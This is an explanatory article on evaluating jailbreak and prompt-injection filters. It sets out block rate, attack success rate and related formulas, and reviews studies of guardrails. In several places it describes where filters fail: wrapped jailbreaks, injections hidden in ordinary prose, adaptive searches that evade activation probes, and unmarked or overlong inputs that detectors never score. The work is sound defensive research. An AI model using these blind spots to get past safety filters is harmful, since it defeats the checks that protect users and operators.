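# Block rate and attack success rate as measures of filters against jailbreaks and prompt attacks

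## What do block rate and attack success rate each count?

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to refuse some requests. People who want the refused content look for wordings that get around this training, and others hide instructions in web pages or e-mails that a model will later read. Companies that build products on these models therefore often add a filter, which reads the text going into or coming out of the model and either blocks it or lets it pass. Vendors and researchers also call this filter a guardrail or a guard model.

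People who test filters mostly report one of two percentages. The block rate is the share of attacks that the filter stops. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that still get the attacker what he wanted. The two measures differ because a model turns down many attacks without help from a filter, though some published work treats them as two ways of stating the same fact.

A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user sends to a model) that tries to get past the model's safety training and obtain content the model would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that tries to override what an application's developer told the model to do. Both definitions follow *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, about the filters it offers with Bedrock, its service for running language models. The page covers only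 attacks that users type themselves. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a filter against prompt injection, also includes indirect attacks, in which the attacker plants the instruction in a web page, a document or the output of a software tool, and the model reads it while handling an innocent user's request.

### The path of a request

Suppose a bank runs an assistant on a language model and someone sends it an attack. The input filter reads the text first. In Bedrock, the developer has to mark which part of the prompt came from the user, and the filter examines only that part. According to AWS, prompt attacks go through unfiltered if the marks are missing. If the filter flags the text, the user gets a message the developer wrote in advance, and the model never produces an answer. Researchers score this as a failed attack. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information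 Decomposition* (2026), for instance, a flagged input stops generation and the attempt counts as safe.

If the input filter passes the text, the model responds. It may comply, refuse, or ignore the injected instruction and carry on with the bank's business. It can refuse because training has given it defences of its own, which *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls internal, as opposed to the external defence of a filter. If there is an output filter, it then checks the response and can replace it with a second fixed message. Some filters can do either job. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, tests one called GuardReasoner both before and after the model.

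In a test, though not in ordinary use, a judge then reads the output and decides whether the attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. *ACTR* (2026), a study of safety across languages, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether the response serves the malicious purpose of the request, not just whether it contains stock refusal phrases. Qin and colleagues could use a simple rule because each of their attacks told the model to output one of 100 preset strings, and a program could check for that string.

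### The rates as fractions

All the attack rates below refer to one attack set, a fixed collection of attack attempts. The guarded system is the model together with all its filters. An attack counts as blocked if any filter stops it. A working attack is one that succeeds against the model without its filters.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Block rate, b | attacks that the filter blocks | all attacks in the set |
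| Attack success rate (ASR), a | attacks that obtain the attacker's goal from the guarded system | all attacks in the set |
| Undefended ASR, a₀ | attacks that obtain the goal with the filter removed | all attacks in the same set |
| Block rate on working attacks, r | working attacks that the filter blocks | all working attacks |
| Benign block rate, f | legitimate inputs that the filter blocks | all legitimate inputs in the test |

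Measuring the last rate requires a second set of inputs that contains no attacks. Yang and colleagues, for example, tested filters on 18,790 jailbreak prompts and 2,000 safe ones. Because the two rates are measured on different inputs, b and f can both be high or both be low, and neither can be calculated from the other.

Now take an invented attack set of 100. The filter blocks 60 of them. The other 40 reach the model, which refuses 30 and complies with 10, and the judge marks those 10 as successes. Then

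b = 60/100 = 60%

a = 10/100 = 10%

100% − b = 40%

The 40% is the share of attacks that got past the filter. Three quarters of those attacks then failed, so 40% is four times the attack success rate. A blocked attack can't succeed, so the attack success rate can never exceed 100% minus the block rate. It reaches that limit only if every attack that gets past the filter succeeds.

This count doesn't determine the undefended rate a₀. It could be anywhere from 10%, if the model would have refused all 60 blocked attacks and the filter prevented nothing, to 70%, if all 60 would have worked. To find out, the tester has to see how the model responds to those attacks without the filter blocking them. Bedrock's "Detect" setting is convenient for this because the filter reports its findings but takes no action. One run through the attack set then gives both the filter's flags and the responses, which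 the tester can judge to get a₀.

In experiments by Qin and colleagues, a₀ varied widely with the developer's instructions. They sent 500 injection attacks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while it classified the sentiment of texts, and repeated this under six versions of the instructions. Under the first version, 178 of the attacks worked, so a₀ was 35.6%. Under the two strongest versions, none worked, but the five existing detectors in the comparison still blocked between 91% and 100% of them. A filter can therefore have a high block rate without reducing ASR at all.

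### Scores, cut-offs and the word "threshold"

Many filters compute a score for the text and block it if the score reaches a cut-off (or, in some filters, exceeds it). Yang and colleagues describe two filters of this type. Perspective API gives a probability for each of several categories of harm, and they counted a prompt as unsafe if any of these exceeded 0.5. The other filter scores perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, on the theory that some attacks read as gibberish. Following an earlier method, they scored safe prompts and set the cut-off at 106, so that the filter would block only about 1% of them. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, is itself a language model and writes "safe" or "unsafe" without showing the user a score.

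If a filter blocks texts that score above a cut-off, raising the cut-off makes it block fewer of them. For example, it blocks a text that scores 0.6 when the cut-off is 0.5, but lets it through when the cut-off is 0.8.

Bedrock's setting works in the opposite direction. The console labels it "Set threshold" and offers None, Low, Medium and High, while the programming interface calls it a strength. Bedrock also rates its confidence that each text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at strength Low blocks only text classified as harmful with high confidence. Medium also blocks medium-confidence text, and High adds low-confidence text. So a developer who raises the "threshold" to High lowers the confidence the filter needs before it blocks.

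An instruction to raise the threshold is therefore useless unless the reader knows which product it refers to. From here on, "stricter" means that a filter blocks more readily, however its setting is numbered, and "cut-off" always means a score. Lowering the cut-off makes a filter stricter, and so does moving Bedrock from Low to High. If a filter gives the same text the same score each time, then anything it blocks at one setting it also blocks at every stricter setting, so neither b nor f can fall as the filter gets stricter.

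### Other names for the same rates, and other rates with the same name

The block rate goes by several names. Statisticians call the share of true cases that a test catches its recall, or true-positive rate. For a filter tested on attacks, this is b. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of prompt-injection detection in web pages, defines recall as the fraction of attacked pages that a detector flags. Yang and colleagues use "defence success rate" for the share of jailbreak prompts that a filter stops. By that measure, Llama Guard stopped 81.64% of a set of unsafe prompts in their plain form and 57.48% after the researchers had turned them into jailbreaks. "Defence" could be misread as the whole guarded system, but the rate covers only the filter. It doesn't show how many of the 42.52% of jailbreaks that got through a given model would have answered. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of injections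 in long texts, reports the share of attacks missed, which it calls the false-negative rate.

The benign block rate is also called the false-positive rate, the false-alarm rate or the overblocking rate. Qin and colleagues use a similar name, FPR-S, but it instead measures the share of non-working attacks that the filter rejects. They count these rejections against the filter because a document with a harmless injection in it may still contain work that the user wants done.

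"ASR" is harder to interpret. *BrowseSafe++* and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) use it as the table above does, to count attacks that reach their goal, and the second also reports the drop from a₀ to a in percentage points. Even with this meaning, the unit can differ. *BrowseSafe++* allows several attempts for each of its 1,024 cases and counts a case as a success if at least one attempt meets the goal, so it reports the first-attempt rate separately.

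Other papers use the letters for something else:

- Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, uses "ASR" for the share of malicious inputs that the detector does not flag, which is 100% − b. The paper's table makes this plain, with a recall of 0.994 beside an "ASR" of 0.006 for its own detector, and 0.688 beside 0.312 for a simple pattern-matching filter. Rai calls the number a proxy and lists among the limitations that it does not describe what the model behind the detector would do. On the invented set of 100 attacks it would come out as 40%.
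- Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, a paper also known as ConceptGuard, use "ASR" for "Attack Safety Rate", the share of unsafe prompts that the model's own safeguards block. Higher is better. Their results table puts it in one column with recall, and the small Llama model they tested scores 0.216 there. A reader who took that for an attack success rate would think the model fairly safe, when it had refused about one unsafe prompt in five.
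- *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) studies attackers who want a filter to raise false alarms. Its "ASR" is the percentage of benign images that the filter wrongly classifies as unsafe after the attacker has altered them, so it is closer to f than to a.

The error is harder to spot when a paper defines ASR correctly. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the response achieves the attacker's goal, but it describes a second measure, for attacks detected and blocked, as the complement of ASR. If that measure counts only blocks, the description is true only if the model never resists an attack by itself.

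### What it takes to measure each one

Calculating b for an input filter requires only the attack set and the filter's decisions. Yang and colleagues chose attacks that need no feedback from a model so that they could test the filters separately from any model's internal defences. The result then holds for any model behind the filter. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, three detectors that read only the input text each got identical detection scores across all six models. For an output filter, b also requires responses for the filter to read, but nobody has to decide whether an attack succeeded.

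Measuring attack success rate requires a running model and a judge, and the measurement must be repeated for each new model. Qin and colleagues had to let the model answer every attack before they could label any of them as successful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* generated one response per prompt with some randomness, and warns that a second run may not reproduce the responses exactly. It also used two judges to score every response, one assessing content and the other applying rules, which is a sensible precaution because judges can disagree about the same text.

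Some defences have an attack success rate (ASR) but no block rate, because they don't block anything. For example, a developer can reword the instructions around untrusted text, or train the model to ignore commands inside it. *LongPIBench* therefore reports error rates for detectors and ASR for these preventive defences, in separate tables. Each measure suits its group, but readers can't use them to compare a detector with a reworded prompt. That comparison would require putting the detector in front of the model, running the same attacks and judging the responses.

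## How much does a given block rate lower the attack success rate?

A filter that blocks 60% of an attack set can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by anywhere from 0 to 60 percentage points, depending on which attacks it blocks. Blocking an attack that the model would have resisted anyway raises the block rate but doesn't lower the ASR.

### Splitting the attack set in two

Working attacks make up a share a₀ of the attack set, and the rest, 1 − a₀, fail against the model alone. Suppose an input filter blocks a share r of the working attacks and a share q of the failing ones. (Qin and colleagues' FPR-S is q under another name.) An attack succeeds against the guarded system only if it works and also gets past the filter, so

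a = a₀(1 − r)

The block rate counts the blocks in both groups:

b = a₀r + (1 − a₀)q

The first term, a₀r, is the amount by which the filter lowers ASR. The second term counts attacks that the model would have defeated without the filter.

In the earlier invented set of 100 attacks, the filter blocked 60 and 10 succeeded. If 40 of the 100 succeed in a run without the filter, then the filter stopped 30 of those 40, so r is 75%. Its other 30 blocks fell on the 60 attacks that fail even without it, so q is 50%. The block rate is 60%, but the filter lowered ASR by only 30 points, from 40% to 10%.

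A tester can recover r and q from the three overall percentages, without records of individual attacks:

r = 1 − a/a₀

q = (b − a₀ + a)/(1 − a₀)

This works only if all three percentages come from the same attack set and the same model.

### The range that a block rate leaves open

Someone who knows a₀ and b, but not how the blocks divide between working and failing attacks, can still put limits on a:

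max(0, a₀ − b) ≤ a ≤ min(a₀, 1 − b)

The lower limit is the best case, in which the filter blocks working attacks first. The filter can't stop more working attacks than it blocks in total, so each percentage point of block rate lowers ASR by at most one point.

The upper limit is the worst case, in which the filter blocks working attacks only after it has blocked all the failing ones. If b is at most 1 − a₀, every blocked attack could be a failing one, so ASR may not fall at all. If b is larger, the filter must also block some working attacks. Every attack that gets through in this case works, so a = 1 − b.

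With 40 working attacks in 100 and a block rate of 60%, these limits are 0% and 40%, so the filter may have stopped every working attack, none of them, or any number in between. In general, the distance between the two limits equals the smallest of a₀, 1 − a₀, b and 1 − b. The range is widest when about half the attacks work and the filter blocks about half of the set. When every attack works, ASR is 1 − b, so the two limits are equal.

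If neither a₀ nor r is known, the only upper limit on ASR is 1 − b. Guaranteeing an ASR of at most t then requires a block rate of at least 1 − t, so an ASR of 5% or less requires blocking at least 95% of the set. Knowing a₀ doesn't relax this requirement unless a₀ is already below t, in which case the model meets the target without a filter. Knowing r as well can relax it a great deal. If 27 of 100 attacks work without a filter, a filter that blocks only 22 attacks, all of them among those 27, lowers ASR to 5%.

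The "ASR" that Rai reports is this upper limit. For Rai's own detector, at most 0.6% of the attacks could succeed, whatever model it protected. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small version of Meta's filter, caught 43.7% of the attacks in the same comparison, so its true ASR could be anywhere from zero to 56.3%.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas treat each attack as a single attempt that either works or doesn't. An attacker who can retry until one gets through will succeed at a rate higher than *a*.

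They also assume that the attacker sends the same text whether or not there is a filter. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested what happens when the attacker adapts to the filter. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and each time ran a new automated search for prompts that would get answers to 100 harmful requests. The search succeeded on 74% of the requests without any safeguard and on 3% with a guard model in place. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. One of those five reads the model's internal activations and distinguishes ordinary harmful prompts from benign ones quite well. It blocked none of the optimised attacks, because the search had moved their scores into the range of benign prompts.

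Putting 74% and 3% into the formula for r gives 96%. This fairly summarizes how much the guard model hindered this attacker, but it isn't a block rate on working attacks, because the two percentages come from different prompts. The figure also depends on the attack. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model on 19% of the requests.

The formulas also apply to output filters and to several filters used together, because an attack fails if any filter blocks it. They don't apply to a safeguard that rewrites the prompt, because the model then answers a different prompt.

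### Same block rate, different attack success rate

Combining the two formulas gives a third, which separates the effect of the block rate from the effect of the filter's selection:

a = a₀(1 − b) + a₀(1 − a₀)(q − r)

If the filter blocks working and failing attacks equally often, as it would by blocking at random, q − r is zero and a is a₀(1 − b). ASR is lower than that if the filter blocks working attacks more often, and higher if it blocks failing attacks more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed use an equivalent formula for two safeguards that see the same input, with a correlation in place of q − r.

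The invented set shows how much is at stake. In every row below, 40 of the 100 attacks work and the filter blocks 60.

| What the filter blocks | Working attacks blocked (of 40) | Failing attacks blocked (of 60) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the working attacks | 40 | 20 | 0% |
| Working attacks more often | 30 | 30 | 10% |
| Both equally often | 24 | 36 | 16% |
| Failing attacks more often | 10 | 50 | 30% |
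| Only failing attacks | 0 | 60 | 40% |

Real filters differ in the same way. *SkillHarm* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents through the skill files they use, tested language models as guardrails that could block each step of an agent's work. For one type of attack, GPT-5.6 Terra blocked 96% of the successful attacks (r) and 42% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded (approximately q). For the other type, the figures were 88% and 40%. Sonnet 5 blocked less overall but also blocked successful attacks more often, with figures of 64% and 26% for the first type and 56% and 14% for the second. These guardrails could read what the agent had done so far, which probably helped them recognise attacks that were taking effect.

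*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example of equal blocking. The injections that two production detectors missed worked about as often (39% to 44%) as those they caught (37% to 46%).

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found both kinds of unequal treatment among five methods that look for prompt injections in a model's internal state. They measured each method with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC is also the block rate for attacks averaged over all possible benign block rates, so it is an average of r when calculated for working attacks alone and an average of q when calculated for failing attacks alone.

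On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, 800 of their 2,000 attacks worked. Two of the methods, PIShield and Attention Tracker, had almost the same AUROC over all the attacks (0.793 and 0.794). But Attention Tracker scored much higher than PIShield on the attacks that worked (0.949 versus 0.637), and lower on those that failed (0.691 versus 0.898).

PIShield learns to tell prompts that contain an injection from clean ones. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has shifted away from the user's instruction, and Gupta and Tembey point out that a model has to draw on the injected text to obey it. In both models they tested, three of the five methods scored working attacks higher than failing ones, and two did the reverse.

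Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that worked, which could exaggerate the contrast because the working and failing groups may also differ in wording. Reworded versions made up 234 of the 569 working attacks on Gemma, the second model, but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The same contrast appeared with Qwen, so the rewording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A filter that mostly blocked failing attacks

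Gupta and Tembey set no cut-off, so their study has no block rates. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off, and its results supply every quantity in the formulas.

The filter scores a prompt before the model writes anything. It inserts a probe of three learned vectors near the developer's instructions and measures the model's attention to the probe. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts turns these measurements into a score between 0 and 1. On other prompts from the same source, the score separated harmful from safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.985, which is excellent by the usual standard for such filters.

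For the main test they took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from the public collection JailbreakBench. They prepared a plain version of each request and a wrapped one, surrounded by text meant to get the model to comply. The five types of wrapper included role-play and claims of academic research. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answered without the probe, so the probe had no influence on whether an attack worked. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers.

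Of the 100 harmful requests, 5 worked in the plain version and 27 in the wrapped version. The attack set is the 100 wrapped requests, so a₀ is 27%.

Luo and colleagues then chose a cut-off on safe prompts, aiming to block 5% of them. The benign block rate on a separate group of safe prompts was 5.7%. At this setting, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 failing attacks (42.5%) and 4 of the 27 working ones (14.8%). The block rate was 35%, and ASR fell from 27% to 23%.

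With a stricter cut-off, the benign block rate was 11.1%. The filter blocked 59 of the failing attacks (80.8%) and 8 of the working ones (29.6%). The block rate almost doubled to 67%, but ASR fell only to 19%. Of the 32 additional attacks that the filter blocked, 28 would have failed anyway.

| | No filter | 5.7% benign block rate | 11.1% benign block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attacks blocked (of 27) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
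| Failing attacks blocked (of 73) | 0 | 31 | 59 |
| Block rate, b | 0% | 35% | 67% |
| ASR, a | 27% | 23% | 19% |
| ASR if both were blocked equally often | 27% | 17.6% | 8.9% |
| Share of passed attacks that succeed | 27% | 35.4% | 57.6% |

The limits derived above would have been no help in predicting this. At both settings they allow any ASR between 0% and 27%.

Luo and colleagues estimate that 24% of the successes at the first setting, about five attacks, got through because the score ranked working attacks below failing ones. This estimate agrees with the gap between 23% and 17.6% in the table. Just over half of the successes came from requests that the filter would have missed even in their plain version. At the stricter setting, they attribute 53% of the successes to the ranking.

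The last row of the table shows that attacks that pass the filter succeed more often than attacks did without it. At the first setting, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 failing attacks but only 4 of the 27 working ones, which left 65 attacks, 23 of them working. The number of successes fell from 27 to 23, but the share of remaining attacks that succeed rose from 27% to about 35%. The share rises whenever r is smaller than q.

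It does not mean that the filter made the system less safe, as Luo and colleagues caution. The share also depends on what else is in the traffic. When they added equal numbers of wrapped benign requests to the harmful ones, the excess over random blocking at the first setting shrank from 8.4 points to 0.7.

Blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random would turn away the same share of legitimate requests as the filter does, but would stop only one or two of the 27 working attacks. The filter stopped 4, about 2.6 times as many as expected from random blocking. Random blocking at b = 35% would stop about nine, but it would also turn away 35% of legitimate requests. The filter is therefore worth having, but its block rate of 35% is a poor guide to how many working attacks it stops.

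Luo and colleagues hypothesise that a good detector of harmful prompts can miss the attacks that matter most because a wrapper weakens the features on which the score relies and separately changes whatever makes the model comply. The filter and the model's own safety training can both easily detect a bluntly worded request, but a well-disguised one can get past both.

The samples are small, so the 95% interval for the 27.7-point difference between the two block rates is wide, from 8.8 to 44.8 points. The number of successes also depends on the judge. A second judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, accepted only 14 of the 27. The score still ranked those 14 low. Its AUROC for ranking working attacks above failing ones was 0.220 under both judges, well below the 0.5 expected by chance.

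The result also depends on the model behind the filter. Luo and colleagues gave the same wrapped requests to Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and left the filter's scores unchanged. On Qwen, where only 10 attacks worked, the ranking was again reversed, at 0.163, with failed attacks tending to score higher than successful ones. On Mistral, where 70 worked, it was 0.491, which is close to no preference either way. A finding that a filter scores failed attacks higher therefore applies only to a particular model and attack set.

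#### The same block rate with a different score

Luo and colleagues then trained a second score on the same internal measurements, using labels for whether each attack had worked instead of whether the prompt was harmful. They always tested it on requests that were not in its training data.

The new score blocked the same number of attacks, but only 6.2% of those it passed succeeded, or about 4 of 65. It must therefore have stopped about 23 of the 27 working attacks and only about 12 of the 73 failing ones. At b = 35%, ASR was about 4% with this score and 23% with the first. Llama Guard's verdict on the prompts fell between the two scores. Among the attacks it passed, the success rate stayed at 26% to 27%, practically the same as without a filter.

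This shows that the information needed to identify working attacks was available before the model answered. It doesn't yet establish that the second score would make a better filter. Luo and colleagues matched the two scores on the share of attacks blocked, not the share of legitimate prompts blocked, so the second could block more or fewer legitimate prompts than the first. It also requires labelled outcomes from the model it protects, and it ranked attacks less well on a more natural collection of jailbreaks, where its AUROC fell from 0.930 to 0.725.

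### What "95% blocked" means for Constitutional Classifiers

When most attacks in a set work, the rates are close together and easy to confuse. The best-known example is a set of filters from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes training one language model to check inputs and another to check outputs. The training examples came from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution.

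Anthropic tested its filters with jailbreaks built around ten questions about chemical weapons. It discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a model without safety training, so the attack success rate without the filters was bound to be high. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, reports that 86% of the 10,000 prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them.

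The post describes this as over 95% of attempts refused. That is 100% − 4.4% = 95.6%, the share of attacks that failed for any reason, including refusals by Claude itself. A later post, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the same result as blocking 95% of the attacks that might otherwise have got past Claude's safety training. This is a different quantity, the block rate on working attacks:

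r = (86 − 4.4)/86 = 94.9%

Neither figure is b. The filters must have blocked at least 81.6% of the set to lower ASR from 86% to 4.4%. The results don't show how many of the 14% that failed against Claude without filters were also blocked, so b is between 81.6% and 95.6%. Confusing the three numbers matters little here because they must be close together when a₀ is 86%.

In another test in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues used a random sample of prompts from outsiders they had paid to attack an earlier version of the filters. Even a model without safety training gave sufficiently detailed harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts. They suspect the figure was low because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions while trying to get past the filters. With safety training but no filters, the ASR was about 14%. The input filter reduced it to 2%, and both filters together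 reduced it to 0.5%.

The formula gives an r of 86% for the input filter and 96% for the pair. The second figure is close to the 95% in the chemical-weapons test, but ASR fell by only 13.5 points here, compared with 81.6 points in that test. Of these attacks, 99.5% failed against the guarded system, but 86% failed without any filter. The block rate could be anything from 13.5% to 99.5%.

The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), changed both the filters and how they were measured. It replaced the separate input and output filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. This helps against attackers who get the model to answer in code, since such an answer may look harmless by itself. To save computation, a probe of the model's internal activations first screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier.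 The final decision combines both scores.

Their main measure of robustness is now the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries from people trying to break the system, instead of a success rate on a fixed attack set. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries, or 0.019 per thousand, and the final system had 1 in 198,000, or 0.005 per thousand.

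These figures can't be converted into a, b or r, because they count successful strategies, while most of the queries were steps in the search for such a strategy, and because there is no corresponding figure for a model without filters. They are also based on few events. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck.

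## Why can the block rate stop rising as a filter is made stricter?

Making a filter stricter by lowering its cut-off raises the block rate only if some attacks score between the old and new cut-offs. If hardly any do, the block rate stays almost flat. This plateau can mean that the filter cannot detect some attacks, but it can also come from the attack set, the way the filter reports its scores, or a model that leaves the filter nothing to block.

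### The block rate as a count of scores

For a filter that blocks at or above its cut-off τ, the block rate is

b(τ) = (number of attacks that score τ or more) / (number of attacks in the set)

The benign block rate f(τ) is the same fraction for legitimate inputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, points out that on a finite test set these rates are step functions of the cut-off. They change only when the cut-off crosses the score of an input in the set.

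In an invented example, a filter scores 820 of 1,000 attacks above 0.95, 30 between 0.05 and 0.95, and 150 below 0.05. Of 1,000 legitimate inputs, it scores 5 above 0.95, 10 between 0.05 and 0.95, and 985 below 0.05.

| Cut-off | Attacks blocked | b | Legitimate inputs blocked | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 820 | 82% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 850 | 85% | 15 | 1.5% |
| Low enough to block 50 more attacks | 900 | 90% | about 343 | about 34% |

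Lowering the cut-off through nine tenths of the scale raises the block rate by three percentage points. Beyond that, the cut-off reaches the scores of ordinary traffic. The last row is based on the assumption that attacks and legitimate inputs have the same distribution of scores below 0.05, so a cut-off that blocks a third of the attacks in that range also blocks a third of the legitimate inputs.

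That assumption can be wrong, in which case a plateau may end abruptly. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a sweep for DrAttack, a type of jailbreak, in which the filter caught none of the attacks at a cut-off of 0.07, 58% at 0.05, 75% at 0.04 and all of them at 0.03. A tester who stopped at 0.1 would have seen the block rate stay at zero and might have concluded that no setting could help. A sweep should continue in small steps until the benign block rate becomes unacceptable.

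A published sweep looks more like the invented one. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a widely available detector from ProtectAI on 2,070 prompt injections. The detector blocked 85.8% of them at the default cut-off of 0.5 and 91.3% at 0.002. So only 5.5% of the attacks scored between 0.002 and 0.5, and about 180 scored below 0.002. Lowering the cut-off also raised the benign block rate from 21.6% to 32.2% on 1,472 harmless prompts about topics such as security and prompt design. Those prompts were meant to be easy to mistake for attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

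Shire and Kim also trained their own detector five times, changing only the random starting point. Each time, they picked the cut-off that best balanced missed attacks against false alarms. The cut-offs ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but the five versions performed about equally well on the test set because moving the cut-off over most of the scale hardly changed that balance.

The block rate at which a filter levels off depends on the attack set. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on eight collections of injections. A ProtectAI detector caught every attack in one collection and none in three others, and averaged 24% across all eight. Their own method, PIShield, caught 98.6% on average at a cut-off of 0.5. With so few attacks left to catch, a stricter setting could hardly raise its block rate. But a ceiling on one set is weak evidence about performance on another.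 PIShield ranked working attacks poorly in Gupta and Tembey's experiments.

### Attacks that score as safe

The most worrying plateaus occur when the filter scores real attacks as low as harmless text. *Confidently Wrong*, by Md Anas Biswas of the University of Portsmouth, examines this in three released detectors: ProtectAI's detector and the 86-million-parameter and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

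Biswas set each detector's cut-off to block about 1% of a collection of harmless prompts, then used the same cut-off in five test conditions. The first used direct injections from the same source as the harmless prompts. The second and third used documents with an injected instruction at the end. In one, the instruction added harmful content such as a scam, and in the other it changed the model's task, for example by making it answer in code. The fourth used jailbreaks, and the fifth used only harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

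The frozen cut-offs were 0.028 for ProtectAI, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard and 0.021 for the smaller one, all far stricter than the usual 0.5.

| Share blocked at the frozen cut-off | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (263) | 45.2% | 46.8% | 16.3% |
| Documents with harmful injected content (60) | 35.0% | 78.3% | 10.0% |
| Documents with an injected change of task (150) | 30.7% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
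| Jailbreaks (396) | 86.4% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| Clean documents (778) | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with typical attack words (339) | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. Biswas also averaged the detector's confidence that the attacks were safe (1 minus the score) over each group of missed attacks. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every group with at least ten misses. It barely differed between the two sizes of Prompt Guard, although the larger one missed far fewer attacks.

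Part of this result follows from the definition of a missed attack, which is one that scores below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.004, the confidence therefore has to exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and checked how far below the cut-offs the missed attacks scored. Their average scores were about 0.001 to 0.007, between two and thirty times lower than the cut-offs.

A stricter setting may still help when a missed attack scores only 0.001, because harmless inputs may score even lower. It depends on how the missed attacks rank against legitimate inputs. For direct injections, the larger Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.942, so a lower cut-off would catch more of them, with some more false alarms. On documents, ProtectAI's AUROC was 0.44 for harmful content and 0.42 for a change of task. Both figures are below 0.5, the value for an uninformative score, so clean documents tended to score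 higher than documents containing an attack. At the frozen cut-off, ProtectAI blocked 39.7% of the clean documents but only 30.7% of those with an injected change of task. There is little reason to expect a lower cut-off to do better.

Biswas then reset the cut-offs so that each detector would block 1% of the clean documents, the fairest setting a developer could choose for this traffic. ProtectAI's cut-off rose to almost 1.0, and the detector missed 98.3% of the attacks with harmful content and 99.3% of those that changed the task. The Prompt Guard models missed between 68% and 100%.

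A fourth detector gave similar confidence figures for a different reason. Biswas prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open general-purpose model, to answer whether a text contained an injection, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On documents with a change of task, it missed 80.5%, with a confidence of 1.000, but its AUROC was 0.909. It blocked only 0.1% of clean documents. Most attacks scored higher than clean documents, though the scores were very close together, so a lower cut-off would catch more attacks.

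Testing for this cause therefore requires legitimate inputs from the same source as the missed attacks. The tester compares the filter's scores for the two sets at full precision, then resets the cut-off for that source. If the filter then blocks more attacks without blocking too many legitimate inputs, the cut-off was in the wrong place. Otherwise, the filter can't tell these attacks from ordinary text.

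#### What the low scores respond to

Another experiment suggests why the detectors rank these attacks so low. Biswas scored harmlessly worded instructions both alone and inside documents. The larger Prompt Guard's scores were near zero in both cases (0.001 and 0.005) and rose only when the wording was harmful. ProtectAI's average score was 0.523 for the instructions alone and 0.070 for the same instructions in a document.

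To test whether the longer text caused that drop, Biswas also surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. This suggests that ordinary prose around an attack lowers its score, while length alone does not. Attackers put indirect injections in ordinary prose, so this weakens a detector meant to catch them.

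### Content that the filter doesn't receive

A filter can score only the text it receives, so a stricter cut-off can't block attacks that never reach it. For example, the Bedrock filter skips prompts without the right marks, and a text filter doesn't check images sent to a model that can read them.

Length limits are a less visible gap. The detectors in *Confidently Wrong* read at most 512 tokens, the word fragments into which models divide text, and an instruction beyond that point would have had no effect on the score. Biswas checked for this. The longest input with an injection had 206 tokens, so the limit can't explain the misses. (The median was only 19 tokens, which is oddly short for an e-mail or a table with an instruction added, and a replication should look into it.)

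Zou and colleagues avoided the limit by dividing long texts into segments and flagging the whole text if the detector flagged any segment. But this makes false alarms on long texts more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 segments.

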